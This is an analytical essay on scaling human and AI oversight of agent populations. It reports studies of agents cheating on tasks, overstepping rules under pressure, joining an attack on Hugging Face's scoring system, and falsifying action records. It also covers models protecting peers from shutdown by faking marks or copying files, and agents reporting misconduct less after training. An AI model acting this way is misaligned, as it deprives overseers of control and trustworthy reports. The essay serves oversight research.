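The formula for clustered samples shows how much these agents reveal about AI models in general. There were 420 agents with a silent teammate, 60 for each model. Their results imply that *r*, the measure of how alike the members of a cluster are, is about 0.7:

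effective sample size = 420 / (1 + 59 × 0.7) ≈ 10

The 420 agents are therefore worth about as much as ten agents drawn independently from many different models.

The similarity between copies helps a company that uses only one model. Sixty runs are enough to estimate DeepSeek's cheating rate on these tasks at 78%, give or take about ten percentage points, and that estimate applies to every future copy in the same situation. An employer learns much less about next year's recruits by testing this year's.

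The danger is a rare fault that all the copies share. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on a given day, about ten will misbehave each day. An overseer who audits 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of catching at least one on the first day.

Now suppose the agents are copies that share a fault, which an unusual circumstance triggers on one day in 1,000. The average number of violations is the same, but the agents all misbehave on the same day. Within a day, *r* is 1, so 1,000 audits reveal no more than one would. An overseer who audits 1,000 agents every day for a year still has a 69% chance of finding nothing. Testing one copy in 1,000 different circumstances would be more useful than auditing 1,000 copies in the same one.

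Agents can also become more alike by communicating. DeepSeek agents cheated much more after a teammate admitted to cheating, and much less after a teammate reported the problem honestly. Among the DeepSeek agents that cheated, 36% described cheating as normal after the teammate's admission, compared with 2% when the teammate was silent. Some called it the team's norm. The message had little effect on models that had usually made their choice before it arrived. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the expected answer into its code before the teammate posted anything.

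An older forum post, *Bureaucracy of AIs*, argues that a group of AIs is safer than a single AI because if one misbehaves, the others will discover and report it. This works only if the others do not have the same fault, and copies of one model may all have it.

### Do models obey the rules unwatched?

A small inspectorate can work because most people follow most rules without supervision. Danish taxpayers, for example, declared 63% of the income that nobody else reported. AI models also follow many rules without supervision, but their compliance depends heavily on the model, the rule and the pressure to finish the task.

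*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on simulated economic tasks. GPT-5.4 broke rules about numerical limits in 3.5% of cases but privacy rules in 33%. For GLM-5, the figures were 2.7% and 42%. Some older or smaller models broke numerical rules far more often, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, which did so in 18% of cases. Compliance with privacy rules did not show the same improvement, and o3-mini, also from 2025, had the lowest rate of privacy violations at 18%.

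Pressure makes violations more common. *Concordat* (2026) tested whether agents would get a user's confirmation before changing a database. Under pressure, agents running on Anthropic's Haiku model skipped this step in 29 of 128 runs, or 23%. In the first set of runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks because the database ended up as it should, so a developer who looked only at results would not notice these violations.

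Models are also more likely to break rules when the rules prevent them from completing a task. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a set-up that made agents keep trying raised the violation rate from 39% to 69% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27% in a commercial model. Agents tended to break the rule if the user was silent or simply agreed with them, but left the task unfinished and reported back if the user asked for the basis of each action.

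Asking about every action takes more human time as the work grows, so the study also tested instructing agents to document their own actions. This reduced violations, but only one of the three models did as well with this instruction as with a user asking questions.

The most capable models do better when a colleague proposes something unsafe. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93% of tests on resisting such pressure and reporting misconduct, while open-weight models resisted in 75%. The remaining failures often came from a model's own judgement that a rule did not matter. On three occasions, Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It refused every time that switching off a check could have harmed someone.

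Researchers designed many of these tests to provoke violations, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. They also did not give people the same tasks, so Shah's comparison with employees remains unsettled. But impossible tasks occur in practice too, and they played a large part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### What can replace fines and prison?

An agent has no savings or freedom to lose, but it may still respond to a penalty within its task. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all received the same reward. They tested it in a game in which each agent chose how many of its tokens to contribute to a common pool. When the agents could punish one another, they contributed 94–97% of their tokens throughout training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31%, and then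 recovered to about half.

Fines had less consistent effects in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which tested whether agents would follow a rule when an employee pressed them to break it. When the employee said the matter was urgent, adding a small fine reduced compliance from 63% to 45% in one model and from 25% to 16% in another. When the employee used a different kind of pressure, the fine raised the second model's compliance from 35% to 84%. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a penalty will work on a model just because it would work on a person.

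Ozer and colleagues told half the teams in their experiment that a human auditor would review their chat, but this had little effect. Cheating was three to eight percentage points lower in those teams. The share of agents that discussed their task in the chat, which the rules forbade, rose from 3% to 6%. Some of these agents addressed the team lead, so they may have seen the chat as a way to reach a person.

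Shutting down an agent stops it from doing further harm, but the operator can replace it with another copy within seconds. The risk of being shut down deters the new copy only if the model's training or instructions make that risk affect its behaviour.

Another approach is to penalise an agent's owner. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield proposes a public register that would link each agent to a person or company. Anyone the agent harmed would then know whom to sue. If the law made owners liable for everything their agents did, owners would have a financial reason to choose safer models and supervise them.

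The register could also serve as an off-switch. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, much as employers must check that a recruit is allowed to work. If the agent broke the law, the authorities could revoke its registration, which would end most of its economic value. Customers and suppliers would do the routine checking, probably by computer, so the registry's staff would not have to grow in proportion to the number of transactions.

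Hadfield also considers treating agents as legal persons, as the law treats companies. Agents could then sue and be sued directly, but they would need assets or insurance to pay claims.

Registration works best for agents that trade openly. It would do little about an agent that steals credentials and never identifies itself, or one that works entirely on its developer's computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company's internal test, with no customer to check their registration.

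### Training a model and its auditor together

Retraining has no close equivalent among human penalties. It can change a model's behaviour without relying on a threat, and the change applies to every copy that uses the new version.

At Princeton University, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treated such training as an inspection game. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides which answers to check. Training makes each model's behaviour more common when it earns points and less common when it loses them. The game has one balance point:

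share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

share of answers checked = gain from a bad answer / (reward for a good answer − reward for a bad answer that is caught)

As in the earlier example of padded expense claims, a higher penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often but doesn't change the share of good answers. With that example's numbers, where the auditor gains 250 points for a catch and loses 50 for each check, 80% of answers are good. This case also includes false alarms. If the auditor loses another 50 points for each one, it has less reason to check, and the share of good answers falls to 67%.

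In general, two models that keep learning will not settle at this balance. As the solver improves, the auditor learns to check less, and the solver can then give more bad answers without being caught. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that changes the rewards during training, to keep answers good without much checking.

They tested this with a small programming model. The solver wrote code or declined to answer. The auditor could write one test meant to expose a bug, and the researchers ran the code to see who was right. After each of 80 rounds, the controller measured the results on separate problems and chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round. It aimed for this scoring:

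| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong code that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct code that the auditor wrongly flags | −0.3 |
| Wrong code that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

The researchers counted wrong code as a "hallucination" because the solver could have declined. The new method reduced hallucinations from 62% to 29% of all responses, with declined tasks included in the total. Training with fixed rewards or without an auditor left the rate at 60% or more.

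On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, the solver's hallucination rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with simple fixed rewards. But the solver declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. By the researchers' scoring, it did worse on this benchmark than the model they started with.

The experiment used one training run per method and a task where running the code shows whether it works. It shows that changing the rewards can keep an auditor useful as the solver improves, but the 52% may not hold for larger models or for work that is harder to check.

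### What if agents risk themselves for the group?

Punishing violators in an announced order works only if those first in the order want to avoid punishment. If they accept it for the sake of the others, the enforcer runs out of sanctions and everyone later in the order can keep breaking the rules.

Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident behaved a little like this. Wijk and colleagues found that some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Some left scripts that would send out details of the scoring process after their own run had ended. These agents would have gained nothing if the scripts worked, and could have lost their score if the scripts malfunctioned. Others tried to crash the program they were meant to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place.

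However, many of these agents thought they had little to lose, because they had seen an answer they were not supposed to have and wrongly believed this would disqualify them. Other agents sought out those that were nearly out of time and pressed them to volunteer. The agent that first proposed the scripts deleted its own shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Most of the agents also expected the attack on Hugging Face to help with their own tasks. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scoring system and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully.

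Threatening to mark a task as failed cannot deter an agent that already expects to fail it. Punishing such agents, like punishing people who cannot comply with a rule, uses up sanctions without deterring them. An operator could prevent some of these cases by removing impossible tasks and giving credit to agents that report them.

Training agents to work as a group does not necessarily make them trust one another. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in a game in which eight agents could each take a small guaranteed payoff or gamble on a larger one that required at least six to cooperate. The share willing to gamble fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff. An overseer would have to test whether a particular model's agents protect themselves or the group, which may differ between situations.

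### Do models report or shield other models?

Collusion among people is fragile because any member may report it. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the Claude agents mentioned their teammate's cheating in 87–97% of their final reports, while agents using other models did so in 0–20%. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so its failure to mention the cheating does not show that it would conceal cheating it knew about.

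These differences suggest that an operator whose team is built on one model could add a few agents from another model that reliably reports misconduct. But the Claude agents only had to add a sentence to a report they were writing anyway. They might behave differently if reporting meant abandoning the task or contacting someone outside the team.

Zarov and colleagues tested that harder kind of reporting at ten points during training, with 30 runs at each. In one scenario, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It never joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. In another, agents had a chance to take control from a human committee. They never took it, but the share of runs in which they raised a concern with an independent inspector fell from 100% to at most 7%.

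In a third scenario, at least 99% of agents refused to sign a false safety report. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68%, and ended at 53%.

Zarov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agents reported less because training rewarded the team's results and never rewarded contacting an outsider. The drop in reporting resembles the drift that worried Shah's critic. An overseer who measured only whether agents refused to take part would not have noticed it.

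Rewards might help, since they seem to encourage human employees to expose fraud. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that AI agents earn a bounty for reporting suspicious behaviour, but only once an overseer has confirmed the report. Other agents could work solely on detecting collusion. Even uncertain reports from these agents would be useful, because they would make collusion riskier.

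Some models do more than keep quiet. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI from shutdown without being told to. Some gave it false marks or disabled the shutdown process, and others copied its files to another server. Rates reached 99% when the other AI had cooperated earlier.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication covering five of the models, confirmed that the effect exists and is generally stronger for cooperative peers, although some rates differed considerably from the original results. It also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad mark. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as they protected the AI.

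The behaviour therefore seems closer to a lenient manager's reluctance to fail a colleague than to loyalty among AIs. An operator still cannot trust a monitor that inflates marks, whoever benefits. It might help if the monitor did not know the consequences of a bad mark or the history between the two agents.

Copies of the same model also behave differently when a decision is close. Most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* reports that one recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

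### What can overseers do to AI but not to people?

Shah's strongest argument is that operators have far more power over AI than employers have over staff. Ozer and colleagues' experiment illustrates this. They assigned teammates at random, controlled every word the fourth teammate wrote and recorded everything the agents did. Running 1,260 agents cost $51, about four cents each, so an overseer could test 60 copies of a model in a new situation for less than $3. Having AI models classify the text from the experiment cost another $26.

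Such tests are less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects them, much as a job candidate does in an interview. Potter and colleagues found that some models pretended to comply, but only when they expected to be monitored. Overseers can partly deal with this by repeating real tasks from the logs and changing one detail at a time.

Agents also have no legal right to privacy, and many write out their reasoning before they act. This helped the investigators of the July incident. At least 20% of the agents whose records they studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but these agents did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, which often stated the plan openly. This is possibly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they have had little reason to disguise it. Developers who penalised suspicious reasoning might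 teach their models to hide it.

An operator can also make some violations impossible. The Concordat system, for example, gave agents the tools to change a database only after the user had agreed. Its agents made no unconfirmed changes, even under pressure. A bank can similarly require two people to approve a payment, but an operator can decide which tools an agent has at every step.

Retraining can correct a fault in every copy at once, but it can also introduce new faults. Within 150 training steps, Zarov and colleagues' model stopped reporting the cyberattack to humans, though it still refused to take part. Overseers therefore need to repeat their tests each time a developer changes the model.

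## Can overseers keep pace by using AI themselves?

AI monitors can let a small team oversee a growing population of agents, but only if the share of work the monitors flag falls as fast as the work grows. The monitors still need more computing power as the work grows.

In the usual proposal, an AI monitor reads everything the agents do. People read what it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to learn what it misses.

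OpenAI runs such a system on its own coding agents. In five months the monitor scanned tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, which went to human reviewers, according to IT Brief Australia. If there were 30 million records, people had to read about one in 30,000. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest alert, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

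The share can be much larger. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, in which the first scan flagged about one in 50.

### How many reviewers a monitor needs

The number of people needed is:

reviewers = (flagged tasks + random checks) × minutes per review / minutes each reviewer works

Suppose agents complete a million tasks a day, and 100 of these involve a serious violation. Suppose also that the monitor has the same error rates as "auto mode", a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a classifier approves or blocks risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 harmful ones. Because the tests included so few harmful actions, the true miss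 rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

At these rates, the monitor flags 83 violations and about 4,000 harmless tasks a day. Suppose people review all of these, plus 500 unflagged tasks chosen at random. If each review takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, the company needs about 130 reviewers.

This table shows what happens as the work grows, with 500 random checks a day throughout:

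| Tasks a day | Violations flagged | False alarms | Reviewers | Reviewers if there were no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83 | 4,000 | 130 | 16 |
| 10 million | 830 | 40,000 | 1,150 | 37 |
| 100 million | 8,300 | 400,000 | 11,400 | 240 |

The original team can handle ten million tasks only if the share flagged falls from 0.41% to 0.041%. A more accurate monitor could achieve this. The company could also flag only the clearest cases, but would then miss more violations. Grouping similar alerts might help too. If copies of one model make the same mistake 500 times, one person may be able to judge all 500 together.

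At 100 million tasks, a more accurate monitor is no longer enough. Even with no false alarms, it would flag 8,300 violations a day, but the original team can review only about 4,600 tasks. The agents would have to break the rules less often, or software would have to deal with some violations by itself.

If the flag rate falls in proportion as the number of tasks grows, the scaling exponent for human review is 0. If the flag rate stays the same, the exponent is close to 1. If it halves each time the work grows tenfold, human review grows fivefold, so the exponent is 0.7.

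The random checks don't need to grow in number, but they rarely find a violation. In the example, the monitor misses 17 violations a day among almost a million unflagged tasks, so 500 random checks have less than a 1% chance of including one. If reviewers found nothing in a month of these checks, they could conclude only that the monitor was probably missing fewer than about 200 violations a day.

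Testing the monitor on known violations measures its miss rate more directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real records of Claude's coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work may differ.

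### Blocking an action without calling a person

The staffing example applies the classifier's error rates to whole tasks, but Anthropic measured them on single actions. If a task involves 50 actions and the classifier has a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. With a million tasks a day, people would have to review about 180,000.

Anthropic avoids this by having the classifier return most blocked actions to the agent with a reason, rather than send them to a person. The agent then usually finds a safer way to do the task. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false alarm therefore normally leads to a retry instead of taking ten minutes of someone's time.

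This works well for honest mistakes, where the main goal is to prevent harm. It works less well if the blocked action was a sign of something worse, because overseers may never look into why the agent attempted it.

### What monitoring costs in computing power

The computation needed by a monitor that reads everything grows roughly in proportion to how much the agents do, with an exponent of about 1. It can still be small compared with the computation needed to run the agents.

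The best published figures come from classifiers that screen chatbot conversations for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that screening added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a very simple classifier checks every exchange using the model's own internal calculations, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system uses about a fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would need to read every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests. The study reports the extra computing relative to the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added 23.7%, the new system adds roughly 1%.

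Auto mode saves computing in a similar way. A quick first check gives only a yes or no, and a longer second check reasons through whatever the first one flags. The first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If the quick check uses 1 unit of computing and the long check uses 20, a harmless action takes an average of 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units, compared with 20 if every action got the long check. However, the second check also clears some harmful actions that the first one flagged, which raises the share of harmful actions missed from about 7% to 17%.

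Suppose a company spends $1 million a day on running agents and 1% of that on monitoring. If the work grows tenfold, monitoring rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a day, but it is still 1% of what the company spends on running agents. Oversight that grows in proportion to the work (an exponent of 1) is therefore much easier to sustain with computing than with staff. Close reading is far more expensive than screening, though. The AI agents that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face cost about $300 per transcript.

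### How well people review what they are shown

About 98% of the flagged tasks in the staffing example are false alarms, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about that often but would miss every violation.

To test how carefully people review an agent's actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

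Using people alongside the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of these. If the testers had caught these at the same rate as the other commands, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code. But real users also approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. When Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. People may therefore review better when they make fewer and more important decisions, although users may also reject plans because they want something different.

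More time and information do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a model's answers after telling them that it was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, being able to research the answers online made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. In the other, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not better overall.

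An earlier experiment found that people working with a model answered questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that this was probably partly because people knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

An overseer can at least test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known violations among the cases they read. In the staffing example, each reviewer reads about 36 cases a day. Adding one planted violation to each reviewer's daily cases would take less than 3% more work and produce about 130 tests a day. It would also raise the share of violations, real or planted, among the flagged cases from 2% to 5%, which might help reviewers stay alert.

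### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

A company may not trust its newest model to monitor itself, and may want an older, weaker model to do it instead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how much this gap in ability matters. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it.

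They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the system that ranks chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or 9%.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. A model that scores 400 points higher on the public ranking does not always score 400 points higher at a particular game. In the debate game, for example, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge.

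Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of models would help. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one stronger still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Control weakens in a similar way as it passes through layers of managers.

Suppose a game favours the overseer, so that when two models are equally able, the one overseeing is rated 400 points higher. If the opponent is 800 points stronger in general ability, a single overseer wins 9% of the time. If the gap is instead split into four steps, with each model overseeing one that is 200 points stronger, the overseer wins each step 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. If the game doesn't favour the overseer, a single overseer wins only 1% of the time, and adding steps lowers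 the chance of success further.

These are the estimated chances of success for the four games, using the best number of steps, when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model put into a program | 10.0% |
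| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge could be right half the time by guessing, while an overseer who guessed in the other three games would almost never win.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often real oversight would fail. The models played only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for chains from fitted curves, assuming that each step is independent. The models were also following instructions to deceive. In Wargames they only described what they would do, and a third model decided whether the escape had worked.

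The games are more useful for comparing methods of oversight. In Debate and Wargames, more able models were better overseers but hardly better at evading oversight, so improving the overseer helps. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than overseers, because stronger attackers more often wrote working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

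An overseer can keep its monitor from being less capable than the agents by using its strongest model, but that model may share the agents' faults. OpenAI mainly uses its most powerful models to monitor its coding agents, and also runs other models, including older ones, on the same records.

Using several models helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there are three wrong answers to choose from, chance alone would produce 33%. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

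Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, 2.9% of violations get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 8.5% get past both, so adding the second monitor halves the misses instead of cutting them by five-sixths.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. It found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used test questions rather than records of agents' misconduct, so they do not show how often two monitors would overlook the same violation.

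Combining different kinds of protection may work better than adding similar monitors. According to Martin, Anthropic used both sandboxes and monitors in its experiment with 1,000 agents because it considers no single layer enough. A properly configured sandbox still works even if every monitor makes the same mistake.

### Will human oversight grow or become a formality?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this to factories, where machines took over most of the manual labour and many workers now monitor and program the machines. They expect companies to pay for this oversight because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to reinforce it.

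Narayanan developed the idea in a keynote speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He argued that writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest includes deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it. As AI does more of the building, he expects people to spend more of their time on evaluation, which he considers hard to automate.

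Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires, because people who rarely do a task become worse at judging it, and people who approve one request after another stop reading them. They expect people to keep approving plans they have not properly reviewed unless companies change how they build and use agents.

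They also warn that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents will learn to sound confident. This prediction comes from related research, and the paper does not test it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They propose regular breaks, practice without AI, and checks by people who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved.

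Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also raises the possibility that some institutions will have no people in them, because agents will outcompete people on speed or cost.

The two sides agree that if a person has to approve every action, as in the most common form of oversight today, either people will approve actions without really checking them or companies that skip approval will outcompete those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor put their hopes in audits, monitoring and automatic limits, with people stepping in when needed. Anthropic's experiment supports the shared view about approvals, but provides little evidence of how well people would do these other jobs.

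The argument that companies will pay for good oversight is strongest for mistakes that cost them money. It is weaker for violations that harm outsiders or that nobody notices, such as when an agent breaks a privacy rule but completes its task.

Both forecasts could come true. Suppose a company's staff increase the share of their time spent overseeing AI from 10% to 50%, while the agents' work grows a hundredfold. Human oversight would grow fivefold, an exponent of 0.35, and become the staff's main activity, but each task would get a twentieth of the human attention it got before.
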